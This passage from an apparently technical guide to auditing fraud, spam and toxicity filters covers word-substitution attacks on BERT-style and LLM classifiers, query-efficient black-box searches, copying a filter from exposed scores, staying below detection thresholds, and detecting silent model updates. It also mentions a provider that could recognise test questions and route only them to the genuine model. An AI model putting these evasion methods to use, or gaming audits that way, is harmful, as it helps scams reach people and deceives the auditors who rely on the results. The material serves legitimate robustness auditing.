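They also reuse the direction of successful edits. If replacing a word lowers the score sharply, the program records the direction from the old word's embedding to the new one's. For the next word, it finds the 100 nearest neighbours and tests only the 30 that lie closest to that direction. The table gives the average number of queries per text against BERT classifiers, with TextFooler as the original search.

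| Texts | TextFooler | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 1,134 | 404 |
| Business reviews | 827 | 471 |
| News stories | 357 | 188 |

The query savings are between 43% and 64%. The paper's headline claim of 3 to 30 times fewer queries depends on a comparison with a slow genetic search, whose results Li and Yang took from another paper. On the film reviews, predicting the important words cut the queries to 430 by itself, and reusing directions cut them to 829.

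Reusing directions doesn't help in a one-word audit, because the program takes the direction from one replacement and applies it to the next in the same message. An auditor could carry directions over from earlier messages, but Li and Yang did not test that. In the 30-word example, dropping the deletion step saves only 30 of 281 queries, enough to cover 39 messages instead of 35. A larger gain would have to come from testing fewer synonyms.

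Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, build a dictionary of substitutions in advance by running many attacks on film reviews. They score each substitution by how much it lowers the classifier's confidence, how often it has changed the label, its importance in a simple explanatory model, and how much it changes the meaning. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes or it has tried 30. It then restores any original word that didn't need replacing. During use, it raises a substitution's score after each success and lowers it after each failure.

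After 2,000 earlier attacks, this method succeeded on 99.7% of reviews, using an average of 27.49 queries per review. That average excludes the queries used in preparation. The paper describes choosing 200 frequent words, 100 reviews for each word and 100 successful attacks for each review, or 2 million successful attacks in total. An auditor with 10,000 queries can't do that much preparation on the vendor's filter.

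The more useful result came from preparing the dictionary on a similar model, after which the program averaged 31.22 queries with a success rate of 97.7%. A dictionary built on BERT also worked on two older kinds of network, with success rates above 96% and 34 to 35 queries per review. The best replacement for a given word differed between the three networks, but the program could compensate by trying several words. It changed about 5% of each review, or roughly 11 words in a review of average length. The differences between networks would matter much more if the program could change only one word.

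Five English teachers gave the original label to an average of 95.6 out of 100 edited sentences, but rated their similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often found them clumsy. The adaptation may make this worse, because it rewards flips regardless of meaning.

Published query counts are hard to compare, even for the same program on the same collection. On one collection of long film reviews, TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries in Li and Yang's test, 733 according to Guo and colleagues, and 107 in the test by Enhos and colleagues. These reviews average 215 words, and ranking words by deleting each one in turn takes one query per word. An average of 107 therefore implies shorter texts or a different ranking step. Auditors can estimate how many queries they will need more reliably by testing a few of their own messages than by using a published figure.

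### Searching with only a verdict

When the filter returns only a verdict, the usual approach is to replace many words with random synonyms until the message passes, then move the text back towards the original, checking that each version still passes. Near the threshold, yes-or-no answers are enough to show which changes are needed to flip the verdict.

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) presents a search designed for tight query budgets. It represents all the word changes as shifts in embedding space and adjusts them to keep both the whole text and each word close to the original, while limiting how many words change. LBA, by Guo and colleagues, instead draws random combinations of edits and favours positions where earlier changes flipped the classification.

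On short film reviews averaging 20 words, TextHoaxer and LBA each made a BERT classifier change its label for 90.7% of the reviews, with only 50 queries per review. The rates are identical because both programs start from the same random procedure. TextHoaxer changed 21.6% of the words and LBA changed 14.0%. Even the lower figure is about three words per review, so neither result is close to an audit that changes only one word.

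Many of these flips are also invalid. Ten volunteers labelled reviews that the programs had edited with up to 100 queries per short review and 700 per long one. They chose the original label for 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 66.0% of TextHoaxer's, and for 90.6% and 88.6% of the long ones, respectively. Guo and colleagues present LBA's score, the highest, as confirmation that it preserves meaning. But the score also suggests that almost three in ten of LBA's short flips had lost the original label. The exact loss is unknown without ratings of unedited reviews.

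Stricter rules lower success rates here too. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) compared seven verdict-only programs, allowing 1,000 queries per text and changes to at most 10% of words, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. On news stories, the best program depended on the model.

| Program | DistilBERT | Qwen2.5, without task training |
|---|---|---|
| HQAAttack | 32.5% | 19.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 27.3% | 10.7% |
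| LimeAttack | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| TextHacker | 9.8% | 19.5% |

Of the four attacks, LimeAttack is the second weakest against DistilBERT but by far the strongest against Qwen2.5, a large language model. The ranking also changes with the test rules. *TextHacker* (2022) reports that its attack beat TextHoaxer by 4 to 9 points on three collections with 500 queries, but the same attack did worse than TextHoaxer against DistilBERT on all four collections that Chen and colleagues used.

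Different programs also flip different texts. Chen and colleagues chained three programs together, passing the original text to the next program whenever one failed. On short film reviews, against an older type of neural network, the chain flipped 52.3% of texts and the best single program flipped 36.5%. Both had a total budget of 1,000 queries per text. An auditor may therefore find more flips by splitting the budget between two different kinds of search than by giving it all to one.

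*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches outwards from the original message. It keeps a few words fixed, randomly hides or alters the others, and checks how often the filter's verdict stays the same. If the verdict nearly always stays the same, the fixed words probably determine it, so the program replaces those. It uses more queries on groups of words that look promising, a strategy statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. Liang and colleagues argue that scoring words one at a time on a surrogate misses groups of words that matter only together.

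With 100 queries per text, the program reportedly achieved a better balance between flipping labels and limiting word changes than seven rivals. To save queries, it skips any text whose label hardly ever changes when words are hidden at random. An auditor can do the same, but has to count the skipped messages as unsuccessful searches, because dropping them would remove the messages that are hardest to flip from the sample and raise the flip rate.

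### Exposed scores and copied filters

In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers showed that outsiders can use a filter's detailed scores to build a working copy of it. Proofpoint's email protection system wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. The researchers collected these messages and trained their own model to reproduce the scores. They studied the copy to learn which features improved an email's score, and could then write emails that scored better on the real system. The public vulnerability database lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634.

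The copy was a surrogate with unusually good training data, because its labels came from the target. The researchers could then test as many ideas on it as they liked without sending anything to Proofpoint. Limiting queries offers little protection when ordinary email traffic supplies scored examples.

Administrators need a filter's scores to set thresholds and investigate mistakes, but senders and recipients usually don't. Vendors can remove the scores from messages before they leave the system, or replace them with a broad category. This doesn't affect the filter's decisions, and it withholds much of the information someone could use to copy the filter. A copier can still train a model on verdicts alone, but will need more of them because each verdict carries less information than a score. Exposed scores are a finding in their own right and belong in the audit report, even if the auditor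 had permission to use them.

### Limits, detection and permission

Rate limits are usually a bigger obstacle than price. At 60 queries a minute, the 10,000-query budget takes under three hours to use, but at 1,000 a day it takes ten days, and the vendor may update the filter in that time. Li and Yang estimated in 2022 that 1,000 queries to a commercial text service cost between 50 cents and a dollar, so the full budget would cost no more than $10.

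A search is also easy to notice. In the 281-query example, every submission after the first is a near-copy of the same message. Detection systems can compare each new query with stored recent ones and slow down or block an account that sends too many close variants. Enhos and colleagues cite one such method, Stateful Query Analysis, as a reason to use fewer queries, but did not test their program against it. They also warn that attackers could prepare a dictionary elsewhere and then stay below rate limits and detection thresholds. Detection therefore works much better against searches that learn mainly from the target than against those that rely on a surrogate.

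It can also produce false alarms, since a shop sending thousands of personalised delivery notices submits near-copies too. Phone networks have the same problem. Salman and colleagues describe operator firewalls that apply rules based on volume and similarity, so a large test sent through the network might be blocked for reasons unrelated to the wording.

An authorised auditor should arrange access with the vendor instead of avoiding these controls. Terms of use commonly forbid automated probing or copying a model, and permission from a bank that rents a filter doesn't bind the vendor that owns it. The written agreement should specify the filter version, the accounts, the number and rate of queries, the output the auditor will see, and whether the auditor may train a surrogate on that output. It should also require that edited scams never reach real recipients and give both sides a contact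 who can stop the test.

The vendor can exempt the audit account from detection while the auditor measures the text model. A second, smaller test with detection switched on shows whether the vendor would have noticed the search. If the two tests were combined, the auditor could not tell whether word substitutions failed because the filter was robust or because the account was blocked.

Some vendors may allow auditors more than query access. Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to run their methods on a model without receiving its weights. For a text filter, the auditor could send a program that computes the gradient ranking on the vendor's computers and returns only the top 20 candidates. This would need no more queries than using a surrogate and would avoid the loss from transferring candidates between models.

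### Whether attackers need gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) question the value of much of this research in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argue that people who attack deployed systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against elaborate attacks. They want researchers to state exactly what an attacker knows and can do, and to include the attacker's costs. By that standard, researchers who assume full access to a bank's fraud filter need to explain how a scammer would get that access, and why the scammer would seek it if using a new phone number or sending the text as a picture worked as well.

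The usual reply is that white-box audits look for the worst case. Gradients help the auditor find weaknesses quickly, but those weaknesses exist even if a sender has no gradients. Suppose 0.1% of the permitted substitutions flip the filter's decision on a message. A sender who picks substitutions at random would have an even chance of finding one that works within about 700 tries. That would be tedious by hand, but a campaign that automatically varied its wording across 100,000 messages would get about 100 past the filter, even if the sender never learned which ones.

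This reply works well for flips common enough to find by chance, but less well for a flip that depends on one rare word in one position, which a scammer without access might never try. The worst case also doesn't show which weakness criminals will use first, so a bank that repaired its filter strictly in order of gradient results could spend months on word swaps while scammers moved their text into images.

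An audit can address both concerns by testing simple edits and the gradient search on the same messages. Random synonyms and rewordings copied from reported scams need no special access, so their flip rate is closer to what an ordinary sender could achieve. If these edits flip many messages, the owner has an urgent problem. If only the gradient search succeeds, the weakness is real but harder to exploit, and its priority depends on how easily an attacker could obtain a good surrogate or a leaked list of flips.

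## Keeping results valid when the deployed model changes

An audit describes a filter as it was when it was tested. Afterwards, developers may retrain the model, move the threshold or add rules, and scammers change their messages. Someone who reads the results six months later needs to know which still apply.

### What can change

The gradient ranking, the list of flips and the flip rate don't all expire together.

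| What changes | Gradient ranking | Old flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | recompute | retest | measure again |
| Threshold | still valid | work out from saved scores | work out in part |
| Text cleaning | valid where the tokens stay the same | retest | measure again |
| Tokeniser | recompute | retest | measure again |
| Added rules | valid for the model | retest on the whole system | valid for the model only |
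| Other signals | valid for the model | retest on the whole system | valid for the model only |
| Incoming messages | compute for the new ones | still valid | out of date |

Moving the threshold changes verdicts but not scores, so an auditor who saved the scores can work out the new verdicts without new queries. In the toy filter, replacing "today" with "meeting" gave a score of 0.599, which flips the verdict at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.5. Saved scores are less useful when the threshold drops. If the search stopped at a flip that scored 0.45 and the threshold drops to 0.4, that edit no longer works, and the auditor has no scores for stronger, untried edits.

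Raising the threshold can lower the flip rate while making the filter worse. Suppose a filter flags 100 scams and the search flips 30 of them. After the threshold rises, 20 of the 100 pass unedited, and the search flips 16 of the other 80. The flip rate drops from 30% to 20%, but 36 scams can now get through instead of 30. When comparing versions, the auditor should keep all 100 messages in the count and list those that pass unedited separately.

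Text cleaning is any change the software makes to a message before passing it to the model, such as removing odd characters or cutting off long texts. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each comment, an undocumented limit. Substituting a word after that point could not flip the result, and a longer limit would give an auditor new positions to test.

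A new tokeniser usually comes with new weights. Changing the tokeniser probably affects the validity of old results the most, since differences in tokenisation also have the greatest effect on transfer between models. It also changes the vocabulary, and κ and ρ depend on which words the auditor tries, so comparing them across versions requires a common word list.

New rules and sender checks leave the model's weaknesses in place but may stop the messages that exploit them. For example, if a bank starts blocking all links to recently registered websites, many reworded scams will fail because of their links. The model's own flip rate is still worth keeping, because the bank may drop the rule later.

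New scams can make a flip rate out of date even if the filter stays the same. One public text-message model that Salman and colleagues tested wrongly flagged only 0.3% of legitimate messages but missed 32% of spam. They suggest such models may have been trained on old collections that don't reflect newer tactics.

### Whether flips survive retraining

Retraining is the hardest change to predict, because it can move every score a little. Suppose it shifts each raw score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the threshold is 0. If the new filter still flags the original message, a flip that scored −0.1 survives 63% of the time, and one that scored −0.5 survives 95% of the time. A search that stops at its first success may collect many flips that barely cross the threshold. Many of these will disappear after any retraining, and similar ones will replace them, even if the new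 filter is no more robust.

Attacks on separately trained models give a rough idea of which results will survive a model change. The dictionary that Enhos and colleagues built on BERT still worked on other networks, although the best individual replacements differed, so general weaknesses may persist even when individual flips stop working. A retrained version of the same network should keep more of these weaknesses than a different network would, unless the developers trained it on the flips.

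Some word substitutions that change a filter's decision can stop working just because the filter was retrained. A developer can measure this share by training the filter twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, and testing the substitutions that worked on the first version against the second. If a later update stops no larger a share of the old substitutions, there is little reason to think the update fixed the problem.

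### Changes that nobody announced

Perspective is the best-documented case of a hosted filter changing without notice. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted about 99,000 text openings in February 2023 that Perspective had scored before September 2020. The number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% reduction, although the paper reports it as 49%. Around 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

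A website that had kept its cut-off at 0.5 would have stopped flagging nearly half of this material, even though the texts had not changed. An auditor who had built a test set from the texts flagged in 2020 would have lost nearly half of it. The change might have been smaller for ordinary comments, because the collection has, by design, equal numbers of texts from four score ranges, which probably put more of them near the cut-off than usual.

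Scores also changed over much shorter intervals. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark less than six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking and moved one model from 35th to 23rd. When they rescored a method for making language models less toxic, published a few months earlier, its measured toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that would explain the drop.

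Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining, since slurs and coded language change. They complain that users had no list of changes and could not stay on a named version. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, posted updates in an online group but said it could not announce every one.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check old results on those texts, but the archive can't score a newly edited message, so nobody will be able to repeat Gil and colleagues' attack on the service after it closes.

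Other commercial services have changed too. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) reports significant shifts in 12 of 36 cases, with some services becoming significantly less accurate over time. *HAPI* (2022), a collection of about 1.76 million predictions from commercial services between 2020 and 2022, includes cases where overall accuracy held steady but the errors moved to different types of data. A fraud filter could improve on parcel scams and get worse on investment scams while its overall accuracy stayed the same.

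### Detecting a change from outside

An auditor with the model's files can record a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any weight does. An auditor with only black-box access has to infer changes from the model's output. Most recent methods for doing this were designed for language models that generate text, where users worry that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. These methods need some adjustment to work on filters.

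In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same 25 prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test. They then check whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do. With about 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included compressing the model's weights and adding a hidden statistical mark to its text. The test detected a mild form of compression much less often. It flagged 11 of 31 real services.

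A model's token probabilities reveal much more than its text about whether it has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches. The test therefore averages ten readings from each period and calculates how often randomly reshuffling the readings would produce as large a difference. On 290 altered models, some with only a single extra training step, their test gave the changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test and 50% for guessing.

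To detect changes in a service that returns only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs. With five such prompts and three answers to each, they reached 0.90 by the same measure. The best rival method that also used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost.

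In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, so the answers come closest to a filter's fixed labels. They ask five questions 50 times each and use a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time about whether another model had replaced the original. Replacing a whole model is a much larger change than an extra training step, so this figure doesn't show that the test is more sensitive than the others.

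The main adjustment is for randomness. Language models usually vary their answers, so asking the same question 50 times is informative, but many filters return the same score for the same message every time, so repeat submissions add nothing. If a stored message has always scored 0.731 and now scores 0.728, something has changed, and no statistical test is needed. If the scores fluctuate, the auditor can average ten readings per message and use the reshuffling test.

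Detecting an update to a filter that returns only verdicts requires testing many different messages. If the update changes the verdict on a share d of messages, the chance that n randomly chosen messages include at least one whose verdict changed is 1 − (1 − d)^n. For 200 messages, this chance is 87% if d = 1% but only 18% if d = 0.1%.

Messages that score near the threshold are better for detecting a model update because, as with near-ties, a small change in score can alter the result. Suppose an update lowers every raw score by 0.1. If 1% of ordinary messages score within 0.1 above the threshold, a random set of 200 contains about two whose classification changes. If the auditor instead chose 20 messages from that band, all 20 would change. A word-substitution audit already produces messages near the threshold, since many of its edits barely succeed or barely fail. The auditor should keep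 some from each side because an update can raise or lower scores.

An alarm shows that the output has changed, but not why or whether the filter got worse. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes to a service's settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same. The absence of an alarm is also only weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of language models, and warns that passing it does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

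### Did the update make the filter safer?

Suppose an auditor takes 200 scam messages and searches for word substitutions that flip the filter's verdict, once before a model update and once after, with the same rules and search limits. The search finds flips for 60 messages before the update and 44 after.

| | Flip found after | No flip found after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip found before | 40 | 20 | 60 |
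| No flip found before | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

An auditor who treated the two runs as independent samples would compare 30% with 22%. The pooled rate is 26%, so

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × 2/200) = 1.8.

This gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the update had no overall effect. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is inconclusive.

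But these are the same 200 scams, so, as in the earlier comparison of two filters, only those with a changed result count: 20 repaired and 4 newly broken. If the update had no overall effect, those 24 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

(20 − 4)² / (20 + 4) = 10.7.

The fall is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13. The p-value is about 0.001, which is strong evidence of an improvement against this search.

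The table required a full search after the update. Resubmitting only the 60 old flips would have missed the 4 newly broken scams. Some scams might also have looked repaired because the old word no longer worked, even though another word now flipped them.

The net change can hide individual changes that cancel out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends tracking the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions. Here that share is 24/200, or 12%. If the update had repaired 12 scams and broken 12 others, the share would still be 12%, but the flip rate would have stayed at 30%. A high share isn't a failure in itself, but the messages whose outcomes changed are the ones to inspect.

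### A schedule for re-auditing

A workable routine has four steps.

1. Record the date of every run, the filter's version, its threshold and its cleaning settings. Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish scoring dates, because a score from a changing service means little without one.

2. Store a fixed set with its scores, for example 200 unedited messages and 200 edited ones. It should include legitimate messages, every important type of fraud, successful flips, and edits that narrowly failed.

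3. Rerun the fixed set every week and after each announced release. This takes 400 queries, far fewer than a full search.

4. When the results move, ask the owner what changed and repeat the full search, on both the old messages and a fresh sample. Repeat it every few months even if nothing moves, since the fixed set covers only a tiny fraction of possible substitutions.

The two monitoring studies by Chauvin and colleagues suggest that an annual audit is too infrequent. The 2025 study found 37 suspected changes across 189 language-model services, or 0.86 per service per year of observation. The 2026 study found changes in 8 of 53 services in 23 days, or about 2.4 per service per year. If changes came at random, a service would have a 42% chance of going a year unchanged at the first rate and a 9% chance at the second. Providers confirmed few of these changes, and fraud filters may follow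 a different pattern, so an auditor should adjust the schedule after a few months of results.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms if the scores fluctuate. A weekly test at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed. Chauvin and colleagues, who checked hourly, recorded a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An auditor can use a less extreme rule and repeat any test that raises an alarm the next day before starting a full search.

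### When the fixed set goes stale

Developers will want to train the filter on the edited messages to repair it. Once they do, they can no longer use those messages to test how the filter handles edits it hasn't seen. The retrained filter could block all 60 known flips, and so appear fully repaired, while a new search on fresh scams still succeeds as often as before.

Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A filter's vendor could do something similar without training the filter, by adding the auditor's messages to a block list. The vendor might not mean to mislead anyone, since blocking known scams is part of the job.

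The auditor can divide the messages into two groups before the first search, give the developers the flips from one group, and keep the other secret. All variants of a scam template have to go into the same group, or the developers will in effect train on the secret messages too. If the flip rate falls much further in the disclosed group than in the secret one, the filter has mostly learned the disclosed examples. The secret group becomes less reliable over time because developers may use its results to choose between filter versions, so the auditor should replace part of it at each full search.

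Replacing messages leaves fewer for the paired comparison, which requires results from both versions on the same message. If the auditor replaces a quarter of 200 messages each time, 150 remain for the comparison, and the 50 new ones show how the filter handles current scams. An auditor who still has the old version can run it on the new messages too and recover the full 200 pairs, so it helps to ask the owner to keep each audited version available until the next audit.

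## Comparing with published tests of spam, phishing, fraud and abuse filters

If one-word edits flip a filter's verdict on 20% of scams, published tests of similar filters can give an auditor some idea of whether that rate is high, but few of them measured the same thing. Many edited characters rather than words. Hardly any used gradients, and most based their edits on the filter's output or made them without using the filter at all.

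### Text-message spam

Salman and colleagues came closest to testing filters as people use them. They sent edited spam to phones running three apps with default settings. Mezo ran on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS ran on an iPhone. The table gives the percentage of spam that each app still detected.

| Edit | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 78.5 | 79.3 |
| Word replaced by a near neighbour | 72.5 | 68.6 | 72.2 |
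| Letter inserted | 62.7 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Letter deleted | 59.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Space inserted in a word | 47.3 | 51.4 | 54.8 |
| Invisible characters added | 42.6 | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 41.2 | 42.7 | 40.4 |

The visible edits could change only the 500 most frequent spam keywords, and they left links, email addresses and phone numbers intact. Replacing words made Mezo miss 19% of the spam it had been catching, and the other two apps miss 13% and 9%. Look-alike letters made the three apps miss between 46% and 54%. One likely reason for the difference is that a near neighbour of a spam word, such as "award" for "prize", is often a spam word too. The filter may never have seen a misspelled or disguised word, although people can still read it.

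Salman and colleagues also tested which character tricks survive delivery to a phone, by sending ten messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone over both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact. A third trick, which uses control characters to reverse the displayed order of text, failed because the sending app corrupted the characters. The paper still lists results for this trick, including Mezo's lowest detection rate, 31.7%. That figure can't represent a real threat, because the phones could not have received the intended text.

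The study also reports attacks on the seven open models that had classified more than 80% of unedited messages correctly. Look-alike letters lowered the detection rates of five of them to between 17.6% and 36.0%. Replacing words lowered the most accurate model's rate from 96.4% to 72.4% and ngadou_bert's from 94.1% to 52.0%. No other edit lowered ngadou_bert's rate as far, so character edits are not always more damaging than word replacement.

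Under attack, the detection rate of one model, mrm8488_bert, rose from 78.3% to 85.2% with replaced words and to 89.0% with inserted letters. A search aimed at that model could not have raised its detection rate, because it would have left alone any spam the model already missed and kept only edits that made it miss spam it had caught. Salman and colleagues therefore probably tested this model on edits chosen without using its outputs. If they did the same with the apps, whose results they read off the screen by hand, the table shows roughly what a sender with no feedback could achieve. An audit that searches for each filter's own weak points should find more flips.

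Training data made a large difference. Salman and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on messages from the same collection as the test set. It detected 99.0% of the unedited spam, 94.1% of spam with inserted spaces and 41.3% of spam with look-alike letters. Three simpler word-counting models detected less than 20% of the edited spam under every kind of edit. The BERT classifier also caught 910 of 913 fraudulent texts from a newer collection, but that collection has no legitimate messages, so this result doesn't measure false alarms.

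The three commercial spam-checking services performed poorly even on unedited messages. SpamHunter detected 14.6% of the spam and OOPSpam 31.3%. Plino detected 83.4% but also flagged 65.0% of the legitimate messages. All three were built for email or general text. The paper gives no attack results for them, and a flip rate for SpamHunter would cover only the 14.6% of spam that it detected.

Several of the paper's figures need care:

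- The text gives SMS Shield's miss rate as 12.96%, while the table gives 27.39%, and the other apps and services show similar gaps. The lower figures are shares of all messages rather than of spam. Plino's two error rates in the text, for example, add up to 39.77%, which is exactly 100% minus its accuracy.
- The model maria_roberta starts the attack test at 99.7% but detects only 68.2% of spam in the main test. Its accuracy on legitimate messages is also 99.7%, so someone may have copied the wrong column.
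- Mezo's 72.5% can't be a share of 300 messages, because that would be 217.5 messages. Some messages must have dropped out, perhaps because they contained no word on the list.
- The prose allows one changed character in each listed word, but the formula allows only one changed word in each message. The results may therefore describe one edit per message or several.

With about 300 messages, each percentage also has a margin of error of around five points, so the apps' different scores under word replacement may be due to chance.

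Salman and colleagues sorted 200 spam messages that the open models had missed and found that 54.8% were promotions, 7.5% were fake account alerts and 3.5% were financial scams. The results are therefore better evidence about advertising than about fraud, and a bank could find a very different miss rate on the messages it cares about. The researchers reported their findings to the developers of the apps and services six months before publication and received no reply, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has fixed the weaknesses.

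Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran a much smaller test in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained DistilBERT on a public collection of 5,574 text messages and reached 98.75% accuracy. They then took a few spam messages, swapped some letters for similar-looking characters, added spaces and appended a harmless phrase. Most of the spam probabilities they display moved only slightly, and no message flipped from spam to legitimate. They designed the exercise for teaching, so they deliberately did not search for the most effective edits. Even if they had chosen ten messages at random, zero flips would be compatible with a true flip rate of up to 26% for those edits, and a search could find others that work better.

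### Email spam

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural networks on three public email collections of about 9,000, 34,000 and 75,000 messages. Their 2025 preprint gives detailed results for the 34,000-message collection, which combines spam with email from employees of the energy company Enron. Five of the networks learned only from the emails, while the sixth, DistilBERT, had already learned from a large body of general text.

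Hotoğlu and colleagues compared three scores for choosing which words to edit. The "replace-one" score blanks out each word of an email in turn and measures the change in the filter's output. Computing it took hours. The "spam weight" score submits each word to the filter as its own message and records how spam-like the filter rates it. This needs one query per word and took less than a minute, but it ignores the surrounding words. The third score uses attention weights, which indicate how heavily a network draws on each word. The researchers call all their attacks black-box, although attention weights come from inside a model.

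They calculated the spam weights on one network, the LSTM, and used them against all six, so the results for the other five measure transfer. The table shows overall accuracy, in percent, after they edited words chosen by spam weight.

| Network | No edit | Synonyms | Words deleted | Words made unknown | Letters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 96.3 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 64.4 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 96.8 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 79.4 |
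| CNN | 98.9 | 97.1 | 77.6 | 88.8 | 77.1 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 97.4 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 96.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 93.8 | 81.3 | 55.4 | 63.7 |

Replacing words with synonyms, the only edit here that resembles a valid word substitution, caused a drop of at most 3.5 points. But many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the program left them unchanged. The drop may be small because few words changed, rather than because the networks resist substitution well. Deleting words or replacing them with an "unknown" marker caused much larger drops, but a spam email without its most spam-like words may no longer make its offer.

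In the first five rows, the harm from inserting letters into a word differed by less than one point from the harm from deleting it. Those networks read whole words, so they probably couldn't use a misspelled word. DistilBERT splits an unfamiliar word into pieces. It did much worse with inserted letters than with deleted words, presumably because the pieces were misleading.

An accuracy of 55% also understates how badly the LSTM did on one class of email. When its accuracy fell to 55.4%, nearly all its errors were in one of the two classes, where it got 93% of the emails wrong. In the preprint, Hotoğlu and colleagues count these errors as false positives but explain them as spam passing for legitimate mail, which most people would call false negatives. They call them false negatives in the abstract of the version published in *Computers and Security* in 2026. Overall accuracy is safer to quote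 because it doesn't depend on which errors are labeled false positives.

According to the same abstract, spam weights consistently make attacks more effective than the other scores do. The preprint's results support this for most edits but not for synonyms, where the replace-one score lowered accuracy more than spam weights did on all six networks, for instance to 94.6% instead of 97.4% on the LSTM with attention. Some rows of figures in the preprint are also identical for different networks or attacks, including the replace-one synonym results for the LSTM and the dense network, so at least one row in each pair is probably a copying error.

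Hotoğlu and colleagues also tried adding whole sentences. Adding a spam sentence to legitimate mail cut the transformer's accuracy to 56.0%, so a newsletter that quotes an advertisement could be mistaken for spam. They also had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the networks classified only 32% to 46% of these correctly, while DistilBERT classified 71% correctly. Because these emails were new rather than edited, the result doesn't measure the effect of substitutions.

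### Phishing email

In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained five conventional classifiers on older phishing emails and legitimate Enron mail, then attacked them by making character edits to about 500 more recent phishing emails. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for three of the classifiers.

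| Classifier | DeepWordBug | Pruthi | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6 | 8.0 | 73.1 |
| Small neural network | 69.1 | 6.1 | 60.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.4 | 14.7 | 25.7 |

The rules explain much of the gap between the three attack programs. Against logistic regression, DeepWordBug changed 30% of an email's words on average and TextBugger changed 58%. The Pruthi program imitates typing errors by changing one character per word in a limited number of words, and it changed only 6%. It also used about 1,425 queries per email, against 76 for DeepWordBug, so a large number of queries doesn't make up for a strict limit on edits. DeepWordBug and Pruthi have identical results against a fourth classifier, a random forest, which is almost certainly a mistake.

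The nearest-neighbour classifier may appear robust only because the search failed to find edits that fool it. The classifier labels an email by comparing it with the three most similar emails in its training data. If all three are phishing, the score is exactly 1 and stays there until an edit brings a legitimate email into the group. Until then, no edit lowers the score, so a program searching for edits that do may stop too early. Testing the classifier on the edits that fooled logistic regression would show whether it is robust to them or the search missed edits that work.

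Kulal and colleagues describe their attacks as having full access to the models, including their gradients. However, the programs they list search by submitting edited text and checking the output. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests have no useful gradient in any case. Sorting studies by claimed access would therefore put this one in the wrong group.

The most useful result is that processing an edited email's text before it reaches the model can restore detection. The search fooled logistic regression on 423 of 438 emails. After the filter's ordinary text cleaning, the model flagged 67 of those 423 again, which lowers the real success rate from 97% to 81%. A version of the filter with spelling correction and word splitting did much better. The search fooled it on 431 of 443 emails, but after correction it flagged 406 of them again, so 25 of the 443 (6%) got through.

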